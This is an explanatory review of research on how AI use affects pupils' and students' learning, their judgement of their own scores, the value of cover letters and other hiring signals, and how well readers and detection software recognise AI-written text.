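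The researchers compared pupils who started using AI in a given month with those who never started. The two groups had almost exactly the same homework and exam scores beforehand. From about six months after the users started, their homework scores were 18% higher and their monthly exam scores 20% lower than they would otherwise have been. The time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. The drop in exam scores indicates that AI did more than inflate their homework marks.

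Homework also became a misleading guide to exam results. Pupils with better homework did better in exams if they didn't use AI, but among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with better homework did worse. In that group, outstanding homework could have a likelihood ratio below 1, meaning that it should make a teacher less confident that the pupil knew the material.

The likely reason is that many pupils were having AI do their homework, which Strömberg and colleagues call outsourcing. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their assignments in under 50 minutes on average, faster than the fastest pupils who didn't use it. Their homework scores were about as high as chatbots achieve on similar questions, but their exam scores were very low. The researchers inferred outsourcing from these times and scores and didn't observe it directly, but it is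 hard to think of another way for so many pupils to do better homework in less time while learning less.

Pupils who said they used AI for an hour a week or less lost about 5% in exams, compared with 30% for those who used it for five hours or more. The top third of pupils by starting marks lost 24%, compared with 16% for the bottom third. This may be because the stronger pupils had been learning more from their homework.

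### Did AI cause the losses?

Pupils chose whether to use AI, so the marks of those who did might have fallen anyway. Gabriel Demombynes raised this objection in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*. In parts of China, many parents leave to find work elsewhere, and their children's marks tend to fall. If some of these children also turned to AI for help, the effect of a parent's absence would look like an effect of AI. Comparing pupils with similar earlier marks wouldn't rule this out, because the absence and the AI use would begin together.

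Strömberg and colleagues reply that shocks such as illness or a parent's departure should also affect pupils who don't use AI. Yet only five pupils in the whole sample saw their average exam score fall by more than 20% over six months without using AI, while a fall that large was typical for pupils who did. The shocks would have to harm AI users far more than other pupils to explain much of the result. Demombynes accepts that the shocks probably played only a very minor part, though the true effect of AI could be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

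The dates pupils gave for starting to use AI are another weak point. Teachers told pupils to check when they had registered for their AI tools, but nobody verified that they did. If the dates were too late, marks would have begun to fall before them, and there is no sign of this in the data. But some pupils may have guessed the date from when their marks began to slip, which is harder to rule out and would make the fall seem to match the start of AI use more closely than it did.

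The effect is also startlingly large, at 1.4 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between pupils. A well-known trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria found a gain of only 0.31. Part of the difference arises because Strömberg and colleagues averaged each pupil's scores across seven to nine subjects. Averages vary less between pupils than scores in a single subject do, which makes the effect larger when measured in standard deviations. In mathematics alone the loss was 0.84 standard deviations, which is still very large.

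The 20% fall in exam scores is also large compared with the time pupils saved on homework, which was roughly two and a half hours a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that practising is worth more than most other study time, and that pupils who outsourced their weekend homework probably outsourced smaller tasks during the week as well. Both explanations are plausible, but the study can't test either. Someone should repeat the study elsewhere before anyone relies on the exact figure.

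In exams that used the same papers across the county, the estimated loss was about 23%, close to the main result. This suggests the main result wasn't distorted much by teachers changing their exams in response to AI. There were also losses in the two major entrance exams, which external committees set and mark. Pupils who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower in the exam for senior high school and 18% lower in the exam for university, but this group was small. Across all users who sat the entrance exams, the estimated loss was about 7%, partly because many had started only recently and the exams cover several years of work.

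### Pupils who kept doing the work

AI users who still spent between 50 and 65 minutes on each assignment got about the same exam scores as non-users who spent the same time. They also got better homework scores, so they were probably using AI for homework without letting it replace their own effort. Their marks had been about average before they started using AI, so they were not simply the best pupils.

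*The 50 Percent Problem*, a critical essay about AI in schools, disputes some readers' conclusion that AI is harmless, or even helpful, if pupils keep working. One of the study's charts seems to show AI users doing especially well when they spent 75 minutes or more on homework, but Strömberg told the essay's author that this part of the chart represents only 20 pupils, each in a single month. After more than five months of using AI, no pupil spent that long, and only four spent more than 65 minutes. Non-users averaged 64 minutes, so AI seems to have left almost no very hard-working pupils among those who took it up.

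The pupils who kept working chose to do so. Perhaps their parents watched them more closely, or they knew better how to learn with a chatbot, so forcing everyone else to spend an hour on homework might not have the same results. Still, the pattern suggests that the damage comes from skipping the work rather than from having AI available. At least one randomised experiment supports this. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI (2026)*, students who could use AI while studying an unfamiliar topic scored higher on later tests taken without it.

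The loss for each pupil also seems to be shrinking. In early 2023, pupils who had started using AI five months earlier scored about 25% lower in exams. In June 2025, the equivalent loss was about 16%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils or teachers may be adapting. The total loss still grew, because far more pupils were using AI by then. Strömberg's team estimates that AI lowered the county's average exam score by 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024, and by 9.9% in June 2025.

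## Do people who work with AI understand less, and do they notice?

The pupils in the Chinese county chose whether to use AI, so something else about them could explain part of their lower exam scores. Researchers can rule this out by deciding at random who gets the AI. They then test everyone on the same material without AI and compare the groups' scores. Some also ask people how well they think they did, which shows whether they noticed any loss.

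Researchers usually report the difference between the groups in standard deviations, so that they can compare tests with different marking scales. Suppose marks in a class average 60, and about two thirds of the students score between 50 and 70. One standard deviation is then about 10 marks. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations is about 3 marks, which would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 62% of it. That would be a good result for a teaching method. Across 747 randomised trials in education, the median effect was only 0.10 standard deviations, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*.

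### Better practice, worse tests

The best-known evidence of a loss in learning comes from a trial in Turkish high schools by Bastani and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. About a thousand students practised maths, either without AI or with one of two versions of GPT-4, and then took an exam without AI. The first version worked much like an ordinary chatbot. Students who had it scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower in the exam, as Fan (2026) recounts in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. The second version gave hints instead of solutions. It raised practice scores by 127%, and the researchers detected no loss in the exam. Even with this version, a teacher who judged by practice scores would have expected far better exam results than the students got.

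A smaller experiment found a similar loss among working programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write complete, correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the total, although Shen and Tamkin report 17%. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average programmer who had worked without AI did better than about 77% of those who had used it. The AI group also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

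The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably gave them useful practice.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
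| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The people in the first and fourth rows worked in nearly the same way, except that those in the first row then asked about the code. Nobody could have told the two groups apart by their finished programs, but their quiz scores differed by 47 percentage points. That difference is weak evidence by itself because one group had two people and the other had four. The programmers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked more questions may have been more curious or capable and would have learned more anyway.

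Fan also describes trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which people who had used AI scored about 0.42 standard deviations lower once they had to work without it. Most of the harm was to those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In an experiment by Barcaui (2025) with 120 participants, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

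### Gains and a tie

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports one with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a 500-word essay on it. Half of them were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of that half did. In a test without AI straight afterwards, the students with access scored 7 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations) than the others, who averaged 56%. In a surprise test a week later, the students who had been allowed AI were still 4 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations). They also wrote somewhat better essays that day, without AI.

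Both test results are somewhat uncertain. In the first test, students with AI access were more likely to admit breaking the rules, and leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second test, but if AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one in that test would turn up about 7% of the time.

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial, with 7,200 students over whole terms, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They invited instructors in subjects such as statistics and data analysis to design AI tools for their own students, and randomly chose which classes got the tools at once and which had to wait a term. They compared results only on exams that barred AI, mostly on paper and under supervision. Classes with the tools scored 0.32 standard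 deviations higher than those that waited. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who were on the team that found the loss in Turkey, also worked on this study.

The margin of error runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true gain could be small. The instructors also knew which classes had the tools, and may have taught those classes with more energy because they had just built something for them. Students in the waiting classes presumably used ordinary chatbots. If so, the trial shows that tools designed by an instructor are better than whatever students find for themselves, but not whether AI is better than no AI.

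In a shorter experiment, reported in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), 334 university students studied from a textbook for 25 minutes to prepare for a test. Those who also had an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher.

Christian Rojas, an economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, taught the same course to two sections, and their scores on paper exams were about the same, according to UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*. He encouraged the 29 students in one section to use AI, with guidance, and barred the 28 in the other from using it. Rojas did not assign students to the sections at random, and he chose the afternoon section to use AI because afternoon sections had usually done slightly worse. With so few students, he could easily have missed a gain or loss of half a standard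 deviation, which is larger than most of the effects in the other experiments, so his result is compatible with nearly all of them.

A finding that two methods are equally good needs the same care. *StudentBench* (2026) concluded that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains among students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. It counted gains as equivalent if they differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. By that rule, the gain at Middlebury after a week would count as no difference.

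*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* pooled 14 other experiments in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it. It found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. That average may overstate the benefit of AI. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to meet a minimum standard, and an analysis of AI in maths teaching that found strong signs that favourable results were more likely to be published. Still, even a rough average above zero is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI generally stops people learning.

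### Why the results differ

Much seems to depend on whether people ask AI for explanations or for answers. The Middlebury researchers read their students' ChatGPT conversations and found that 61% of the users had only worked with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, while 9% had only had it do the work for them. Graders rated this second group's first essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of the control group, who had no AI. A week later, without AI, the same students wrote slightly worse essays than the control group. This is what we would expect if AI had improved their essays without improving their understanding, but the group had only about six students, and they too had chosen how to use the tool.

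Six experiments address that problem by randomly choosing which people to steer towards a particular way of using the same AI. For example, some made the tutor withhold answers, and one required students to take notes. In four of the six, including the Turkish trial, people steered towards doing more of the thinking themselves scored higher afterwards, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, a tutor with built-in guidance did no better than plain ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice made students paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores.

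This is decent evidence that how people use AI matters, but it doesn't show that they should always struggle alone first. In the textbook experiment, some students had to read by themselves before they could open the tutor, while others could use it from the start. Most of the gain came from the second group.

The time people spend may matter just as much. At Middlebury both groups worked for about 33 minutes, and since nobody could leave early, the students with AI had little reason to rush. They spent a slightly smaller share of the session writing and a slightly larger share reading and searching. The Chinese pupils spent much less time on their homework, and Shen and Tamkin had told their programmers to finish as fast as they could. The Middlebury researchers warn that their result doesn't mean widespread use of AI will raise learning, because students elsewhere can use it to save time.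 That seems right, and the time saved may explain much of the conflict between the experiments and the field data. Rojas's students are a partial exception, since those with AI reported spending less time on homework and exam preparation but did equally well.

The results also don't consistently show AI looking good in quick tests and bad in later ones, as one might expect if people forget what they never properly worked out. Shen and Tamkin found a large loss within the hour, while Li's team found a gain in exams at the end of a term. The Middlebury gain shrank over the week, but the drop could be due to chance. The surprise test after 45 days fits the expected pattern, but it is a single experiment.

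### Guessing one's own score

Calibration is how well people's confidence matches their performance. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law-school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They averaged 13.0 correct answers, about three and a half more than people who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study, but they thought they had got 16.5 right.

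The first study by Fernandes and colleagues suggests that AI makes people overconfident, but it did not include its own group working without AI. Their second study, with 452 people, added one and offered participants money for guessing their scores accurately.

| Out of 20 questions | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Average guess | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |

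In the second study, people overestimated themselves by nearly the same amount with and without AI, because their confidence rose along with their scores. The headline of Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore stronger than this result supports. In the first study, AI users did overestimate themselves more than the earlier test-takers, but the earlier group had taken part in a different experiment.

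AI didn't make people worse at spotting their own mistakes either, though they were poor at it even without AI. AI users had been more confident in a randomly chosen right answer of their own than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 62% of the time, compared with 61% for people without AI. Guessing would give 50%.

Much of the AI users' error seems to have come from overrating ChatGPT rather than themselves. According to Aalto University, most of them asked it only one thing per question, and many simply accepted its answer. When the researchers ran ChatGPT on the test by itself, it averaged 13.7 correct answers, slightly more than the people using it. Participants in the first study thought it would have got nearly 18. Someone who copies answers from a source they overrate will overrate their own score too. Participants did give AI some of the credit. On average, they guessed they would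 have got 11.6 without it, well below the 16.5 they thought they got with it. Their guess of 11.6 is probably still too high, since people without AI score about 9.5.

One widely repeated finding is that participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more. This held in both studies, but the correlation was about 0.2, so differences in reported understanding account for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Participants rated their own knowledge of AI, and someone who exaggerates that may exaggerate their logic score as well. The finding is therefore weak evidence that learning about AI makes people overconfident, but it gives some reason to doubt that teaching people about AI would be enough to make their self-assessments accurate.

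### Knowing what one has not learned

People can misjudge their score and still know that they didn't follow the reasoning. Psychologists were studying this second kind of self-knowledge before chatbots. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil had people search the internet for explanations of things like how a zip works. They then rated themselves better able to explain unrelated topics, which they hadn't looked up, than people who hadn't searched. This held even when the comparison group read the same explanations without searching for them. The researchers concluded that people mistake access to information for their own knowledge. The work is about search engines, and it didn't measure how well people could actually explain things.

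Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, proposes a similar account for AI, in which people judge their ability by the quality of what they produce with it. The logic-test results fit this account, since the guesses rose with the scores. The learning experiments fit it less well. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had used AI rated their own learning lower than the others did, and they had in fact learned less. At Middlebury, students with AI handed in better essays in the first session, but both groups rated their knowledge of their topic at just under 5 out of 10.

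The Middlebury students underestimated their scores. After the second test, both groups guessed that they had answered about 37% of the questions correctly, but they had got 51% right. Overconfidence evidently depends on the task, and perhaps on whether people have just sat a test that showed them what they didn't know.

Working with AI may also correct people's expectations of it. The Middlebury students who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect of 3.9. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points.

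### What an outsider can infer

If Tom tells his teacher that he understands his parking report, he may well believe it. The teacher still shouldn't give his claim much weight, because people sound almost as sure when they are wrong. In the second logic study, AI users' average confidence was 86 out of 100 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong. Without AI, the gap was only slightly wider, and the averages were 78 and 73. In both cases, sincere confidence has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. An admission of not understanding is probably stronger evidence, since people have little reason to invent one.

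Good work done with AI doesn't reliably predict good work without it either. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults solve logic puzzles in three rounds. In the second round only, participants could take hints from a simulated AI that was always right. The researchers then used everyone's second-round results to predict their third-round results. The predictions were too high for people who had taken hints and too low for people who hadn't. The error for hint-takers was modest, at 0.22 correct placements a minute when they averaged 3.42, but each hint revealed only one of a puzzle's six positions. A teacher could overestimate a student's unaided ability by much more if a chatbot wrote the student's whole essay.

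You can infer little about what someone understands just from the fact that they used AI. Suppose we pick one person at random from each group in an experiment. If scores on the unaided test are normally distributed, the person who worked without AI would score higher about 70% of the time among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, but only about 42% of the time among the Middlebury students tested right after their session. It would help more to know how the person used the AI and how much time they still spent on the work.

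An outsider often can't even be sure that somebody worked without AI. In the first trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. A quarter still did in the second, after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to a different recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens.

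## What has happened to the signals employers rely on?

Employers must choose among applicants before seeing any of them do the job, so they rely on letters, tests and interviews. AI can now help applicants with all three. The best evidence of its effects is on cover letters, because the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com gave two teams of economists millions of applications from before and after workers could generate them with one click.

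### Letters at the press of a button

On Freelancer.com, an employer posts a job, such as building a website, and freelancers reply with a price and a short letter. In April 2023 the company gave members on its more expensive plans a button that generated a letter from the job post and the freelancer's profile. Employers couldn't see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied 5.8 million applications sent over eight months that year. How well each letter was tailored to the job was measured by how much its important words overlapped with those in the post.

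Access to the button raised tailoring by 19%. Weaker writers gained most, and workers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation better than average gained about half as much as the average worker. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, meaning a private chat with the employer, from 7.4% to about 7.8%. That estimate would disappear if callback rates for workers with and without access had already been diverging slightly, and Cui and colleagues call it only suggestive.

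Meanwhile, letters in general lost influence. Before the button was introduced, better-tailored letters got more callbacks. Afterwards, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The change came within a month. It was larger among employers who had recently hired on the site (51%) than among those who hadn't (29%), perhaps because recent hirers remembered what applications used to look like.

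The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the button, so employers may have recognised some of them. But it also weakened by 36% for letters written without it, though some of those writers may have used ChatGPT instead, which the researchers couldn't see. Still, anyone who kept writing careful letters by hand probably got less credit for it than before.

Workers could edit the generated letter before sending it, but more than three quarters sent it within a minute. When a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on a letter, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average chance of 0.44%. This doesn't prove that editing helps, because workers probably spend longer on letters for jobs that suit them, which they would be more likely to get anyway.

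### What the letters used to reveal

An employer's reaction to a letter doesn't show whether the letter deserved it. Galdin and Silbert could check this for coding jobs on the same site because they also had the star ratings employers gave for the finished work. Their data cover 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024.

A language model graded about 1.6 million of the letters on nine questions. Five were about how far the applicant had engaged with the job, for example whether they understood how complex it was. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and a professional tone. The engagement questions counted double, and a letter scored zero on them if the applicant had changed less than 4% of an earlier letter. On a small sample, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

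| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helped an applicant as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result with a letter 3 points better | 5 percentage points | None detectable |
| Extra chance of a five-star result with twice as long spent on the application | 3.5 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |

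Before ChatGPT, an application letter one standard deviation better helped an applicant as much as lowering their price by $26, when prices averaged $149. Employers valued engagement with the job, while general qualities such as good English made no detectable difference, so polish was not misleading them the way it misled Dr Fox's audience. They were right to value engagement, because applicants who wrote better letters tended to do better work.

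The letters seem to have worked by revealing applicants' effort. Galdin and Silbert timed how long each applicant took to apply after opening the job post. The average was only a minute and a half, but applicants who took longer wrote better letters and, if hired, were more likely to earn a five-star rating.

By 2024, time spent still predicted good work nearly as well as before, but employers could no longer tell from a letter how long someone had spent on it. Letters written with the button averaged 11.9 points, more than twice the old average, and those that people spent longer on scored slightly lower. Letter scores varied more than before, but a high score could now simply mean that someone had pressed the button.

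Time spent and past reputation still predicted five-star results. They should have stopped doing so if AI had instead made the coding itself so easy that anybody could earn five stars. The 2024 figures come from only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to rule out a link between letters and results as strong as the old one.

Employers still gave better letters some weight in 2024, although the letters no longer predicted results. The premium for a better letter had shrunk from $26 to $15. Scores had also spread out, so the premium per point had fallen more, by nearly two thirds. Employers may still have been adjusting, or good letters may have become a signal that lasts without carrying information, which Spence's model allows.

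### Who loses when letters stop working

Those results were observed, but Galdin and Silbert's estimate that the most able fifth of workers would get 19% fewer jobs comes from a simulation. Using data from before ChatGPT, they estimated applicants' ability, how much doing the job would cost them and how much employers would pay for ability. They then simulated the market without letters.

Employers in the simulation had to choose by price and by facts such as the applicant's country and reputation. Those facts accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. Able workers also tended to have higher costs, so they struggled to compete on price. The least able fifth got 14% more jobs, and average pay fell by 5%. Employers hired less able workers but paid them less, which left employers about as well off as before. Able freelancers bore most of the loss, so employers might have little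 reason to fix the problem.

The real market has not changed that much, because letters kept some influence and employers turned to other signals. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger after the button arrived. Over the first five months, they saw no change in winning prices or in the shares of jobs filled and completed. Over the longer period that Galdin and Silbert studied, the average winning price fell from $113 to $108, which is close to the simulated drop, but much else changed between 2021 and 2024.

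Relying on reputation also puts able newcomers at a disadvantage. Those with no reviews could once stand out by writing a careful letter, but now they have fewer ways to do so.

### Recruiters who were not simply fooled

Students looking for a first job usually have no track record for an employer to fall back on. In *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) asked 137 students in their last semester at two Dutch universities to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. They randomly gave some students access to ChatGPT for the hour and blocked it for the others. Two recruiters from the relevant company then graded each application without knowing about the experiment.

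Letters students wrote with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher. As on Freelancer.com, the weakest gained most, improving by 0.32 standard deviations near the bottom of the range. But the recruiters were not clearly more willing to interview the students who had used it.

This is probably because ChatGPT most clearly improved the parts of the letter that mattered least, the opening and closing sections. The recruiters' interest in an interview depended more on how clear the letter was and how well the student explained their motivation. Neither improved by a statistically significant amount, although 73% of the students whose chats Abbas Nejad and colleagues analysed had asked ChatGPT to write or improve the part about motivation. ChatGPT reduced language errors by 37% but made the letters harder to read by using longer words, which may explain why the recruiters didn't find them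 clearer.

The experiment was small, so its finding on interviews is weaker than it sounds. The results are compatible with anything from ChatGPT cutting the odds of a better interview rating by about a quarter to more than doubling them, a range that includes the small rise in callbacks on Freelancer.com. The students also used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current systems. A student who gave a current system a few honest details could probably get a convincing paragraph on motivation.

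The researchers then asked 401 other recruiters to grade some of the same letters. They told one group nothing about ChatGPT, told another that some of the writers had used it, and told a third exactly which ones had. The second group tried to pick out the letters written with ChatGPT and were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The recruiters in the first experiment probably couldn't detect AI use either. They avoided being misled only because they gave little weight to what ChatGPT had improved.

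Recruiters who knew which applicants had used ChatGPT did not penalize them. But compared with recruiters who knew only that some applicants had used it, they were more eager to interview the people who had written the best letters without it. Abbas Nejad and colleagues see this as a reward for good human writing.

A less encouraging explanation is also possible. Vague suspicion may have lowered recruiters' opinions of honest writers' letters, and certainty may have only restored them, since recruiters who had heard nothing about ChatGPT liked the top letters written without it nearly as much as the fully informed group did. However, the experiment included only two such letters, so something peculiar to one of them could have produced the whole pattern.

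### Cheating in tests and interviews

Evidence on the later stages of hiring consists mostly of surveys. The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), which represents British organisations that recruit students and graduates, reports that AI misconduct and record numbers of applications are disrupting recruitment (ISE, 2026). In its survey, 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct by applicants, according to Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026). The problem seems to be spreading. In ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment*, 15% of employers in 2025 said they had never suspected or identified cheating in assessments, down from 22% a year earlier.

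The 92% covers all kinds of misconduct, including unauthorised AI use. It also combines suspected and proven misconduct, and a recruiter's suspicion may be very weak evidence, as the Dutch experiment showed for letters. ISE shares its detailed misconduct data only with members.

The figure is also a share of employers, not of applicants. If each employer tested 1,000 people and only one applicant in 400 did something suspicious, about 92% of employers would still see at least one case. Asking applicants gives a better idea of how common AI use is. In a 2025 survey reported by Prospects Luminate, one in ten students said they had used AI to complete online tests or during interviews. Other students may have used it without saying so, and some of those who reported using it may have had permission.

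Some recruiters think they can spot a candidate who is reading answers from a hidden chatbot during a video interview. The head of a Manchester recruitment firm told Tech Times UK that the signs include delays, filler phrases and unnatural language. But nervous people and people speaking a second language also pause and use filler phrases, so these signs may be about as common among candidates who aren't using a chatbot as among those who are.

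In ISE's survey, 79% of employers were reviewing or redesigning their recruitment because of AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back*. In Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live conversations and perhaps live tests for more valuable jobs. Galdin also suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job and seeing how it goes.

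Interviewing people in person, without devices, has the same advantage as supervising an exam, but most employers can do it only at the end of the hiring process. The average graduate vacancy in Britain attracts 140 applications, so interviewing every applicant for half an hour would take 70 hours. Employers therefore have to shorten the list first, usually with the letters, forms and online tests that AI has made less informative. An interview can expose weak applicants who got through this stage, but by then the employer may already have rejected strong ones.

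### AI as the judge

Employers can also use AI to screen applicants. In a one-way video interview, the applicant records answers to set questions, and a person or an AI system scores them later. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, describes a study led by Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia, which involved hundreds of online job seekers. Applicants who expected an AI system to judge them admitted to more exaggeration than those who expected a person, and the researchers' analysis of the videos supported this finding.

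The AI system gave the same scores to applicants who exaggerated their qualifications as to those who described the same qualifications honestly. Human evaluators generally gave the exaggerators lower scores. An employer using the system would therefore fail to detect exaggeration and would encourage it.

Applicants exaggerated less when the researchers told them what the system would look for, such as facial expressions and particular keywords. They behaved as authentically as applicants who expected a human judge. But applicants who know the keywords can also rehearse them, and Lakhiwal acknowledges that other research has found people gaming criteria they know about.

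The study tested whether evaluators notice exaggeration, which differs from noticing a lack of understanding because a modest applicant can still be incompetent. A recording also doesn't allow follow-up questions. An AI interviewer that holds a conversation might do better or worse, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

AI systems may also favour applicants who use AI. In the Dutch study, ChatGPT graded the students' letters by the same criteria as the recruiters and consistently gave higher marks to those it had helped to write, though it wasn't told which they were. The recruiters also gave these letters slightly higher grades, so some had improved, but Abbas Nejad and colleagues regard ChatGPT's grading as biased. If an employer used such a system for the first sift, students who wrote their own letters could lose out before any person had read them.

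### Are the people hired any worse?

Few studies follow applicants into the job. The Dutch experiments measured only recruiters' interest in interviewing applicants, and the Georgia study measured only interview scores. The star ratings on Freelancer.com are the best evidence on later performance, but most jobs there take a few hours or days. Cui and colleagues found that completion rates held steady, which is mildly reassuring, although a freelancer can complete a job without doing it well.

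More than a third of the 144 organisations in another ISE survey said that graduates they had hired were not meeting expectations, according to Times Higher Education's *Employers fear graduates lack adaptability as AI reshapes work* (2026). HRreview's *Over half of employers are worried that student use of AI is ‘misrepresenting skills’* reports that 48% of employers worried that graduates were using AI to overstate their skills, and 52% worried that school and college leavers were. It also reports that employers see a mismatch between how candidates perform during selection and what they can do in the job.

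That is what we would expect if AI had inflated applications. But employers also blame the pandemic lockdowns, during which many of these recruits studied, and the recruits' limited work experience. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare recruits who used AI in their applications with similar recruits who didn't.

Even a company that kept every letter and every later appraisal would have trouble measuring how well the letters predicted performance, because it sees only the work of people it hired. Someone hired despite a poor letter probably impressed the employer in another way, perhaps in conversation, and may do as well as someone with an excellent letter. Letters would then look useless among the people hired, even if they were a good guide to the whole pool of applicants.

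Galdin and Silbert face the same problem, and note that it probably made letters written before ChatGPT look less informative than they were. The problem is less likely to explain why the link between letters and results later vanished. Once employers gave letters less weight, applicants with poor ones had less to make up for, so the distortion should have shrunk.

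## Can readers tell from a finished essay, paper or proof?

Teachers, editors and hiring committees often see only the finished work. They may want to know whether the author used AI, whether the work is right and whether the author understands it, but answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Ines could use a chatbot for her parking report and still understand it. Tom could write his without AI by copying a friend's method, and get the right answer without understanding it. An economist who works alone and knows the subject well can still make an arithmetic mistake.

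### Recognising AI text

Most people are bad at recognising AI writing, but people who often use chatbots for writing can be very good at it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, hired nine people to judge 60 short articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half to the same headlines. The four readers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also mistook about half of the human ones for AI, so they did little better than chance. The five who often wrote or edited with chatbots caught 93% and misjudged about 4% of the human articles. They received no training or feedback on their answers.

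The experienced readers looked for words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The others tended to suspect any unusual word or neutral tone. They also took good grammar as a sign of a human author, although people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does. They were nearly as confident as the experienced readers, rating their confidence 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4. The Dutch recruiters who could not identify ChatGPT's cover letters may have had the same problem.

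The five experienced readers then judged four more sets of 60 articles. These included text from other AI systems and text the researchers had disguised by having an AI paraphrase it or telling the AI to write more like a person. The researchers also ran detection software on all 300 articles.

| | AI articles missed | Disguised o1-Pro articles missed | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
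| Majority of the five readers | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Pangram | 2.0% | 10% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 14.7% | 53% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars | 33.3% | 93% | 1.3% |

The panel did impressively as a group, but its members were less reliable individually, and a teacher usually reads alone. One of the five readers caught none of the disguised articles from o1-Pro, an OpenAI system. Another wrongly accused seven of the 30 human authors in the same set.

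The false-positive rates are also less certain than they look, because they come from only 150 human articles. A panel that wrongly flagged 1% of human articles would still have a 22% chance of flagging none in a sample that size. Professional journalists wrote those articles, and readers may wrongly flag work by students or people writing in a second language more often. The AI systems date from 2024, so the miss rates may not hold for current ones.

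Readers have even less to go on in mathematics homework, where there is little prose to judge. Richard Borcherds, a Berkeley professor who won the Fields Medal, sees "no easy way to tell the difference" between human and AI work, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*. He now gives students credit for handing in homework on time, even if the answers are wrong. He argues that grading for correctness pushes students to use AI and penalises honest students. He calls his own system "not a very good" one. It does at least keep homework marks from being mistaken for a measure of what students know, but their knowledge then has to be assessed another way.

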